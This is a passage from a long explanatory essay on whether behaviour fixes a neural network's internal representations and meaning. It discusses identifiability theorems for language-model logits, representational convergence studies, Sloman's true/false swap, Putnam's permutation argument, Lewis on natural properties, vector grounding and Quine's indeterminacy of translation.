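One objection is that the team looked at the wrong units. If the trained network encodes features as directions spread over many neurons, its single neurons will look messy even when the whole representation is tidy. The team replied that many of the patterns are too fine and too unlike a skull for this to be likely. They also moved the weights in random directions, a test that does not favour any choice of units. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape. This answers the objection well, at least for the skull.

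It is less clear how far the result extends, because the team analysed only three pictures in depth and the trained networks had to use layouts that had evolved along with another solution. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the disorder comes from optimising for a single fixed target rather than from gradient descent itself, and they expect other methods to produce similar disorder when used this way.

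They also think that large language models may have the same problem, and give the example of GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials when asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 in all three when asked to total 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that the model did not use a single procedure for adding. They concede that such errors become less common as models grow, but argue that the disorder in their internal representations could remain.

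Later evidence on addition supports the opposite conclusion. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, a much newer language model, uses the same compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Kumar and colleagues would count this as a unified representation. The finding covers only one skill in one model, but it shows that ordinary training can produce such a representation.

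### Why identical probabilities constrain the last layer

So far, "behaving alike" has meant giving the same answers. Many networks also give a probability for every possible answer, which is much richer evidence. Roeder and colleagues proved that, within a large class of networks that includes most language models, networks that give identical probabilities must have nearly the same representations in their last layer.

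In these networks, the last hidden layer turns an input *x* into a list of M numbers, f(*x*). The network also stores a list of M numbers, g(*y*), for each possible output *y*. To score an output, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, written f(*x*) · g(*y*). These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them to probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

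The sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

Now suppose that another network, with lists f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Take any two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x)

Each pair of outputs provides one such equation. With M pairs that are independent of one another, there are enough equations to solve for f(*x*), and the solution has the form

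f(x) = A f′(x)

where A is the same invertible matrix for every input. One representation is thus a linear transformation of the other. It may be rotated, stretched or slanted, but not bent or cut up and rearranged. If a straight boundary separates true statements from false ones in one network, a straight boundary also separates them in the other. Distances and angles may differ.

Anderson had more freedom in constructing his mimics, because he could always choose a new decoding process to undo the translation. Here the network's design fixes the last decoding step, and only linear translations are compatible with it. Pylyshyn proposed holding the mind's basic operations fixed to limit theorists in a similar way.

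The theorem depends on several conditions:

- **Enough outputs.** There must be at least M + 1 of them, and their lists must differ in enough independent ways. Language models easily have enough: GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs and a few thousand dimensions at most. An image classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 units does not.
- **Equal size.** Both last layers must have the same number of dimensions.
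- **Exact agreement.** The probabilities must be identical, not merely close.
- **The last layer only.** The theorem leaves open how the earlier layers arrive at f(*x*).

### Almost identical outputs

Two separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the third condition is crucial. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether near agreement is enough. They measured agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

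Their answer is no, which they prove by constructing two networks. In the first, each output has its own direction in the last layer, like numbers around a dial, and the activations for each input point closest to the direction of the right output. The second network has the outputs in a different order around the dial. Both networks give the highest probability to the right output. The order only affects how they divide the remaining probability, because outputs next to the right one get slightly more of it. If we scale up the numbers in the stored lists g(*y*), the right output takes almost all the probability and the difference between the networks' outputs almost disappears.

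In a simulation of this construction, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the representations stayed near 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that one representation is a linear transformation of the other.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained image classifiers whose last layer had only two dimensions. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two performed equally well, but the similarity between their representations was only 0.55. The example doesn't show that networks with almost identical probabilities can differ this much, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. In a simpler task, wider networks learned more similar representations.

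A later result by the same group identifies a measure of output that does constrain the last layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits directly, where small probabilities count as much as large ones. They prove that

similarity ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

Here d is the typical difference between the two networks' logits, and μ measures how much the logits vary in the direction of least variation. If d is small enough, the representations must be close to linear transformations of each other.

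A small KL divergence guarantees this too if neither network gives any output a probability below some limit τ. But the guarantee is nearly useless, because d² may be as large as the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

The team tested the practical consequences with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". In an artificial task with seven classes, students that matched the teacher's probabilities and students that matched its logits were both right 99.9% of the time. The similarity of their internal representations to the teacher's was 0.58 when they matched probabilities and 0.999 when they matched logits. In another test, the teacher classified pictures of birds, and a linear readout of its last layer could also recover features such as crest colour. Students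 trained on probabilities classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but a linear readout recovered the features barely better than chance. The readout worked much better on students trained on logits, though still not as well as on the teacher.

These results also show why the clock and pizza algorithms are not a counterexample to the theorem. The two algorithms give the same answers, but the pizza's scores contain an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. An observer who could read the scores could therefore distinguish the algorithms without examining the internals of either network.

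### Do capable models converge?

Networks may be more alike internally than the theorems require. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were approaching a shared statistical model of the world. If so, we could infer a good deal about a system's internal representations from knowing that it is very capable.

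To test this, researchers give two networks matching inputs, such as a set of photographs and their captions. One measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks' activation spaces. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar the pair is in the other. Follow-up work in 2025 examined how the trend depends on model size, length of training and type of data.

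Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise similarity scores. With CKA, unrelated networks score as more alike when they have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Neighbour counts largely avoid this. If each input has ten neighbours among 1,000 others, unrelated networks will share about 1% of them at any width. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, and two of 48 layers allow 2,304, so the best match is likely to be higher by chance.

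Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that photographs no longer went with their captions, and recalculating the score many times. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced as real. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. There was still similarity across networks in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours.

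This may understate how much models converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

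Studies of language models suggest that a shared design explains part of the resemblance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made them less alike. The remaining similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

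*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that convergence depends on design. Words on related topics clustered together reliably in three of the four models tested, but synonyms that looked different did so in only one. This fits shared patterns of word use in the training text better than a shared grasp of meaning, though the data were inconclusive. Landau and Keren argue more generally that two models could learn the same accidental correlations, so a match between them does not establish what either represents.

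### What the observer needs to know

Someone who sees only the text produced by an online language model can prove that the model distinguishes certain inputs. Someone who also sees accurate logits for every possible next word can reconstruct the last layer's activations up to a linear transformation, provided they know how many dimensions that layer has and that the model computes its output from it with the standard formula. Neither observer has any guarantee about the earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the theory to them as an open problem.

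For those layers, the best outside evidence is how the system was made. Networks with the same design, data and training method often turn out alike, as the disc-shaped addition networks did. The skull networks had the same layout and drew the same picture, but they had different histories and were very different inside. Knowing a system's history can therefore help rule out some candidates that behaviour cannot exclude, as a limit on the number of states did for Moore's observer. However, a shared history only gives reason to expect similar internals, and does not support a proof as Moore's limit does. For example, some classifiers placed trucks beside ships and others placed them beside horses, though they all had the same design and training data.

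## Why structure alone leaves the meaning of symbols open

An observer with full access to a network could settle the structural questions that its outputs leave open, because they could see every state and every rule that leads from one state to the next. They might still not know what the states are about. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, explained why in 1985 by comparing the rules of a symbol system to the axioms of geometry. Axioms partly define words such as "point" and "line" by limiting what the words could stand for. Take three simple ones:

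- Any two points lie on exactly one line.
- Every line has at least two points on it.
- No line has all the points on it.

Three dots and the three strokes joining them satisfy these axioms. So do three people and the three two-person committees they can form, if "point" means a person, "line" means a committee and "lying on" means belonging to. The axioms do rule out some subjects, such as a club whose only committee includes every member. Adding "There are exactly four points" would rule out the three people, but four people with six two-person committees would satisfy the longer list. No axiom in this vocabulary can make the system about dots instead of people, because enough people could form committees to match any arrangement of dots and strokes.

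The procedures in a program have a similar effect. A robot that uses its internal structures to guide its movements and predict the results can succeed only in certain environments, but there may be more than one.

Sloman concluded that such symbols have incomplete meanings, so some sentences containing them are neither definitely true nor definitely false. He thought the symbols could still be useful. Physicists work with terms that tests of sensory data cannot fully define, and later theories extend their meanings. Someone blind from birth can use colour words in nearly the same sense as a sighted person, because much of their meaning lies in their connections with words such as "surface", "edge" and "stripe".

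He also thought that some symbols in an ordinary computer have a simpler kind of meaning, no matter how people interpret them. A memory address refers to a location because using the address makes the processor read or change that location.

### Swapping "true" and "false"

The meaning of symbols for truth values is harder to determine, even inside the machine. A computer's manual may specify that 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". Sloman pointed out that the formal operations are equally consistent with the reverse, provided that "and" and "or" are also swapped.

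For example, a burglar alarm might have two sensors. The door sensor gives 1 when the door is open, and the light sensor gives 1 when the room is dark. A gate combines the two signals, and the siren sounds when the gate gives 1.

| Door sensor | Light sensor | Gate | If 1 means "true" | If 1 means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true **and** true is true | false **or** false is false |
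| 1 | 0 | 0 | true **and** false is false | false **or** true is true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false **and** true is false | true **or** false is true |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false **and** false is false | true **or** true is true |

"Not" stays "not", because it exchanges the two values either way. Engineers can build any logic circuit from "and", "or" and "not", so the swap works for circuits of any size.

The swap can also extend to the meanings of the sensor signals. On the usual reading, the signals stand for "The door is open" and "The room is dark", and the alarm's rule is to sound the siren if the door is open and the room is dark. On the swapped reading, they stand for "The door is closed" and "The room is light", and a 1 marks a sentence as false. The rule is then to sound the siren unless the door is closed or the room is light, so "if" has become "unless", as Sloman noted. Both readings are accurate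 in every situation.

Inferences also remain valid after the swap. A program that derives "*p* and *q*" from "*p*" and "*q*" infers one truth from two others. After the swap, it infers that "*p* or *q*" is false because "*p*" and "*q*" are both false, which is equally valid. Sloman therefore denied that a completed derivation must signify truth, even in a programming language such as Prolog, which works by proving things.

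### Can anything make 1 mean "true"?

Sloman suggested three differences between truth and falsity that might settle whether a machine's stored sentences should be read as true or as false. One is that the machine could check the sentences and reject those that fail, so that those that survive count as true. He conceded that the checking could contain errors. A further difficulty is that we can read the store as a list of falsehoods, and the checking as a search for entries that have turned out to be true and no longer belong there. Surviving the check therefore does not establish that a sentence is true.

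Another suggestion was a "redundancy convention", in which the machine drops one of the two markers and a sentence's presence in its store stands for the value that marker represented. People do this when they write letters without adding "true" after every sentence. But people also keep lists of what is false. A border officer can take a number on a list to mean either that "this passport is stolen" is true or that "this passport is valid" is false, and will stop the same travellers either way.

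Sloman also linked beliefs to desires through truth, which he took to be the value of whatever stored information generally enables a machine to satisfy its desires by rational planning. The word "generally" is needed because a true belief can ruin a plan when combined with a false one. Suppose that a robot wants to charge its battery, stores "The charger is in the kitchen" with the value 1, drives to the kitchen and charges. If 1 meant "false" and the sentence kept its meaning, the robot would be finding its charger by going where it believed the charger was not. We would have no explanation for regular success of this kind, so we can reject that interpretation.

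The robot's desires do not rule out the complete swap, because it changes the sentence as well. Under that swap, the robot holds it false that the charger is somewhere other than the kitchen. This is still the belief that the charger is in the kitchen, in another notation, so the choice makes no important difference. Desires therefore rule out the swap that would have mattered, at least in machines that have desires. A burglar alarm has no desires, so only its owner's purposes could rule out that swap.

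### Exchanging the objects

Hilary Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, imagined a larger exchange in which "cat" refers to dogs, "dog" refers to cats, and every other word is reinterpreted so that the same sentences stay true.

Let I be an interpretation. It assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, or a set of pairs if the predicate expresses a relation. Let h be any one-to-one map of the domain (all the objects the language is about) onto itself. The rival interpretation, Iₕ, sends everything through h:

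Iₕ(name) = h(I(name))

Iₕ(predicate) = {(h(a), h(b), …) : (a, b, …) ∈ I(predicate)}

Suppose a domain contains three objects: Tibbles the cat, Rex the dog, and the mat Tibbles is lying on. A function h maps Tibbles to Rex, Rex to the mat, and the mat to Tibbles.

| Symbol | Under I | Under Iₕ |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | Tibbles |
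| "is a cat" | {Tibbles} | {Rex} |
| "is on" | {(Tibbles, the mat)} | {(Rex, Tibbles)} |

"Tibbles is on the mat" is true under both I and Iₕ. Under Iₕ, "Tibbles" stands for Rex and "the mat" stands for Tibbles, and that pair belongs to the new set for "is on". "Rex is a cat" is false under both interpretations. Under Iₕ, "Rex" stands for the mat, which is not in the new set for "is a cat".

The same holds for every other sentence. Because h is one-to-one, a group of objects belongs to the old set exactly when its image belongs to the new one, so simple sentences keep their truth values. "And", "or" and "not" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to, and "every" and "some" range over the same domain as before. There are six such maps for three objects, including the one that changes nothing, and 3,628,800 for ten.

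The exchange leaves a few interpretations unchanged. For example, "is the same thing as" still pairs each object with itself after h. Putnam later claimed that any predicate true of some things but not of everything has a rival interpretation that makes the same sentences true. Ed Keenan found that identity is an exception when there are finitely many objects, and Barr (1997), in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, proved that the claim holds for infinite domains.

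In 1981 Putnam extended the argument to all possible situations. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes his example. He defined "cat\*" to mean cherries in any world where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats in any world where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and quarks in all other worlds. "Mat\*" is defined similarly, but means trees where "cat\*" means cherries. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. So knowing every possible circumstance in which a system would accept a sentence would not be enough to determine what the sentence's words refer to.

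Putnam applied the problem to the computer model of the mind, in which the brain stores sentences in an inner language, "mentalese". If the brain's understanding of this language consists only of its program for using it, and that program deals only with what is inside the computer, then nothing determines which external things the words refer to. This complements Anderson's argument, in which the translation f changed the internal representations but kept their subject matter. Putnam's h changes what the internal states are about and leaves every state as it is.

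A description can fix the reference of a new word when the words in the description already have meanings. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, which works because "murder" and the other words in the description are already understood. Lewis accepts that descriptions can introduce a few new words, or even a whole family of them, but he thinks Putnam has refuted the idea that they could fix the reference of an entire language at once. Anyone who tries to infer a network's meaning from its structure alone faces the same problem, because no part of the network comes with a meaning to start from.

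### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument, as Lewis acknowledges. Bertrand Russell held that our knowledge of the external world is knowledge of its structure, the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know very little about the world. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, his reply rests on a theorem that, for any structure, any collection with the right number of members has some system of relations among its members with that structure.

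Suppose a machine has three states, where the first leads to the second and the second leads to the third. The relation consisting of the pairs (Moon, teaspoon) and (teaspoon, Napoleon) has the same structure. A relation with this structure can be defined on any three things, so someone who learns only that the states share their structure with something outside the machine learns only that there are at least three things outside it.

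One answer is that a list of pairs is not a genuine relation. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends a version of this answer, in which structural claims are about relations "in intension". Such claims concern what it is for one thing to stand in the relation to another, not merely which pairs stand in it.

Newman's objection bears on a common kind of evidence about language models. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared how three models arranged colour words in their activation spaces with how similar the colours look to people. They found a modest but statistically significant match. The researchers chose the relation, similarity of colour, in advance, so Newman's theorem does not make this finding trivial. But Williams warns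 that structural correspondences are easy to find, and that the models might be tracking how people use colour words instead of the colours themselves. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts because the colours are similar, an arrangement that matches the statistics of the words will also match the colours.

### Cameras and cables

Sloman argued that a machine without cameras or arms can think about the same world as a machine that has them, even though a causal link to the world seems the obvious way to exclude wild interpretations of symbols. In his example, one machine runs a program, P1, and has television cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal. The other has only the terminal and runs P2, which is P1 without the parts that deal with the cameras and arms. P1 can learn about the Tower of London by looking at it, whereas P2 has to learn about it from someone else.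 Sloman likened P2 to a blind and paralysed person, who can still think about the world, and to palaeontologists, who can think about animals they know only from fossils.

He did think some causal link was necessary. A machine with no links could have only general thoughts of the form "there is something with these properties and relations". It could not think about the Tower of London in particular, or about magnetism as it exists in our world. In the three-object domain, a causal link rules out the rival interpretation if light from Tibbles, and not from Rex, causes the machine to use the symbol "Tibbles".

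Causal links leave several ambiguities. The symbol also depends on the light itself and on the image in the camera, the same difficulty as with Fodor's dog and the thermostat. Putnam points out that the main cause of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, and all of P2's beliefs come through text. The alarm's sensors respond to the door and the light, but their responses are compatible with both "The door is open" with 1 for "true" and "The door is closed" with 1 for "false". Sloman himself held that causal links reduce the ambiguity of reference but never remove it.

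Putnam raised a more radical objection. He argued that saying a word refers to whatever causes its use in the right way is "just adding more theory", because the map h can reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with every other word. The sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to say 'cat'" then stays true, although "cat" now stands for dogs. Putnam argued that the word "causes" could help fix what "cat" refers to only if some "metaphysical glue" already attached "causes" to one relation.

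Lewis answered that this misunderstands the proposal. A causal theorist asks for an interpretation that assigns to each symbol the thing that in fact causes its use. Making the sentences about causes true is not enough, since h can always supply an interpretation that does so. Light from Tibbles reaches the camera no matter how anyone interprets the word "causes". A sceptic can still ask what the words in this answer refer to, and then ask the same about the next answer. Lewis grants that the rules of debate allow this to continue for ever, but he denies that it counts against the truth of what the theorist said.

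This seems right, and especially convincing for machines. An engineer who interprets P1 uses a language she already speaks. If Putnam's doubts about her language were sound, they would apply to everything she says about cats, and she would have no special reason to doubt that P1's symbol stands for them. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam meant the radical indeterminacy as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism, and he did not think that "cat" might really mean dogs either. He rejected the idea that someone could specify the whole use of a language and still have its interpretation left to find. "We interpret our languages or nothing does," he wrote. Lewis disagreed, because he thought that what we refer to depends partly on facts we do not choose.

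### Natural properties

Lewis held that some ways of classifying things are more natural than others. All silver things have something in common, and so, to a lesser degree, do all metal things. The coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, taken together, make a much less natural unit. Building on an idea from G. H. Merrill, Lewis proposed that more natural things and classes are more eligible to be what our words refer to. On this view, the right interpretation best balances making what we say true against choosing eligible referents.

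On this view the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural, but we can define them in terms of physics through a long chain of definitions. A random collection of objects would need a far longer chain. Words can still stand for unnatural properties if there is good reason. Lewis's example is "grue", which philosophers use for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise.

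Naturalness deals well with Putnam's "cat\*" and Newman's list of pairs. It also counts against most permutations, but not all of them in a very small world. Under Iₕ, "is a cat" stands for dogs, which are as natural a kind as cats, and "is on" stands for whatever relation holds between Rex and Tibbles. If Rex is chasing Tibbles, that relation could be chasing, which would make the whole interpretation quite natural. With many objects and many relations among them, it would be a great coincidence if a map turned every familiar relation into another natural one.

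The remaining ambiguity is between candidates that are about equally natural, such as "open" and "closed", or the temperatures of the thermostat's strip and its room. Lewis admitted that rabbits are only a little more eligible than the stages of a rabbit's life, which come from Quine's example about translation. He thought a sensible realist should accept this much indeterminacy.

Putnam called Lewis's special classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and he could object that a theory of naturalness is also just more theory. Lewis's answer is again that the referents must be natural, not merely make a theory of naturalness come true. He added that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts that properties differ in this way.

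### Training history and the vector grounding problem

Language models once closely resembled P2 because they took in and produced only text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers inside such a model could refer to anything in the world without people interpreting them. They adapted the question from Stevan Harnad, who raised it in 1990 about the symbols in older AI programs.

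Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It has never connected a signal with a coconut, so it seems unable to mean coconuts by anything it sends.

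Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through evolution, learning or training. They argue that language models carry such information indirectly, because people who interact with the world wrote the training text. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium even though they learned about it from others.

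The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of a model's training, rewards it only for predicting the next piece of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by rewarding answers that people prefer. If those people prefer accurate answers, this stage favours internal states that help the model match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states have the function of tracking the world, and that they can misrepresent it when they fail. Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is does not settle whether its states refer to anything.

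Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games without any information about the rules or the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activation space that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. When they flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board made prediction easier, so training plausibly selected for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, because most text does not follow rules as strict as a board game's.

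On this view, what a model's states refer to depends on the model's history, as in the case of Swampman. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if an untrained model's random weights happened to match those of a trained one, the untrained model's states would refer to nothing until some training began to give them content.

Giving a model camera input does not remove the need for a history either. A model that only learns to match photographs with captions may represent nothing beyond the match. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the case for representation is stronger for newer robots, because their training links what they see, how they move and whether they succeed.

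### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams gives an example in which training history could settle whether a model's answer is right. Suppose that Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote "Warsaw". A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams thinks that training determines the task. A model that has only been pre-trained is predicting text, whereas human feedback can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

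This removes much of the ambiguity, but not all of it. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and Williams explains that the habit survived because these were usually flies, or nutritious objects. That history counts against reading the frog's internal state as "black speck", but it fits both "fly" and "food". Human feedback has a similar weakness. Judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so the training fits both the task of answering accurately and the task of telling judges what they believe. If the judges had not heard about Kraków, they would have rewarded "Warsaw".

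Knowing what task a model performs may not tell us what its internal states represent. A model that only predicts text might represent countries' real capitals and then adjust its answer to suit the speaker, such as someone who is bad at geography. It might instead store which city names tend to go with which countries. Williams proposes distinguishing these possibilities using cases where the facts and the word statistics differ, as they may for Australia, whose name may appear more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics more closely, and compare how much each change improved performance.

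Existing experiments show that the models tested use their internal structure, but not whether that structure represents places or patterns of words. Jack Merullo and colleagues extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it when the model was about to answer "China". The model then tended towards "Beijing". The method often raised the right city in the model's ranking without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Yida Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' real locations, and two models became much worse at naming the right country. But as Williams points out, they did not run the same test with word statistics. Chen and colleagues also scored the models on geographical facts, although both models had only learned to predict text.

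### What people use the system for

People's purposes for a system might fix what its states represent. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that this account suits AI systems better than one based on training history. A system's "deployment function" is what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded predicting text.

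Designers' intentions can arguably give functions to the parts of a neural network, even though designers seldom know what those parts do. The argument is an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracks. The Romans wanted durable concrete and knew nothing about the plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they made the concrete durable. In the same way, an internal state has the function of carrying information about capitals if that is how it helps the chatbot answer correctly, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

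This account suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its present job. It also implies that the accidental copy of a trained model has content as soon as someone uses it. The content of a state can therefore change even when nothing inside the network does. If one customer uses a model to answer questions about Poland and another uses it to imitate how people write about Poland, the same activation may represent the capital in the first use and a habit of speech in the second. The account also depends on how the state makes its contribution, so it requires Williams's experiment, as the historical account does.

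Putnam's objection is stronger against users' intentions than against causal links. An intention to ask about Warsaw is itself a representation, and something has to make it about Warsaw. Users can give a machine's states content only if their own thoughts already have it, whether from causes, history or natural properties. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but an account that relies on it does not explain how a model's states could have meaning independently of anyone else's thoughts.

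Purposes may also be too coarse to determine what the parts represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that the contents of a model's states could be partly or wholly alien, because training may lead the model to track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but that people have never identified. A user's wish for a correct answer would then give such a state a function, but there might be no human word for what the state represents.

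## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

Sloman's robot drives to the kitchen and charges its battery. We can conclude that it believes the charger is in the kitchen only if we assume that it wants to charge. If it wanted to avoid the charger, the same drive would suggest that it believed the charger was somewhere else. An action is evidence about a belief and a desire together, and different combinations of the two can explain the same action.

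Suppose that a woman finds carrying an umbrella a nuisance, which costs her 1 unit of satisfaction. Standard decision theory predicts that she will take it if

P(rain) × (cost of getting wet) > 1

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella may give rain a 50% chance and rate the harm of getting wet at 4, or she may give it a 5% chance and rate the harm at 40. The expected harm is 2 either way, so she takes the umbrella in both cases.

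Observing more choices helps. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences are orderly enough, an observer who knew all of them could work out numbers that represent her beliefs and desires. But the numbers may not be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, examine a theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which people rank propositions by how much they would welcome the news that they were true. They point out that these preferences normally fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its value. Here are two interpretations of an employee who is waiting to hear about her pay:

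| News | Gloomy: probability | Gloomy: value | Hopeful: probability | Hopeful: value | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rises | 20% | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pay stays the same | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Pay falls | 40% | −0.5 | 20% | −1 | −0.2 |

On the gloomy interpretation, she thinks a cut is more likely than a rise but would not mind it much. On the hopeful one, she thinks a rise is more likely but dreads a cut. The value of vaguer news, such as "Your pay won't fall", is the average value of the outcomes it leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. That comes to 0.33 on the gloomy interpretation and 0.25 on the hopeful one. On both, she would welcome this news less than a rise and more than no change. The two interpretations also rank every other combination of these outcomes in the same order, so we cannot tell from her preferences which is right.

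A bet does not settle whether someone thinks a pay rise or a pay cut is more likely. Suppose we offer her $10 for correctly predicting either one, and she bets on a cut. Concluding that she thinks a cut is more likely assumes that $10 is worth the same to her in both cases, but it may be worth more after a cut. Leonard Savage's theory does give unique probabilities, but it assumes that people have preferences about acts with exactly the same result in every possible state of the world. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that many such acts are impossible. For example, no act could have the same result whether a meteorite wiped out humanity or humanity survived for another 200,000 years.

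### Quine's rabbit

If the observer does not know the person's language, there is a third unknown, which is what her words mean. Quine's best-known argument about translation is set in a jungle, where a translator meets a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the argument at length. It has five premises:

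1. The translator's only evidence is which sentences the speaker accepts or rejects, and in what circumstances.
2. The speaker accepts "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view, and rejects it when there is only an owl.
3. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage of a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" referred to either of these, the speaker would give the same answers.
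4. The translations conflict, because a rabbit is not the same thing as its ear or a moment of its life.
5. Nothing determines what words mean except how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances.

The first four premises show that the evidence underdetermines the translation. Adding the fifth shows that the translation is also indeterminate, because nothing but behaviour could settle what "gavagai" refers to.

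One objection is that the translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would suggest that the word refers to whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replied that the translator would first have to translate "is the same as". If she translated it as "is part of the same rabbit as", the "yes" would fit rabbit parts equally well. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine by arguing that some translation, however odd, would always fit the answers.

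Quine preferred a second argument, about whole theories. Two theories may agree about everything observable and disagree about the rest. A translator who believes one of them could still attribute either to the speaker, because both fit everything the speaker says about observable things. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence also fits rival theories in physics, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that choosing a physical theory settles all the physical facts but leaves the choice between translations open.

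Robert Kirk replied that the second argument works only if the speaker's responses to observable events are the only facts about translation. That is close to the premise that only behaviour determines meaning, and the dispute seems to depend on whether that premise is true. Someone who thinks that a speaker's brain or history also helps determine meaning can accept that behaviour fits many translations and still hold that one is correct.

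### Davidson's charity

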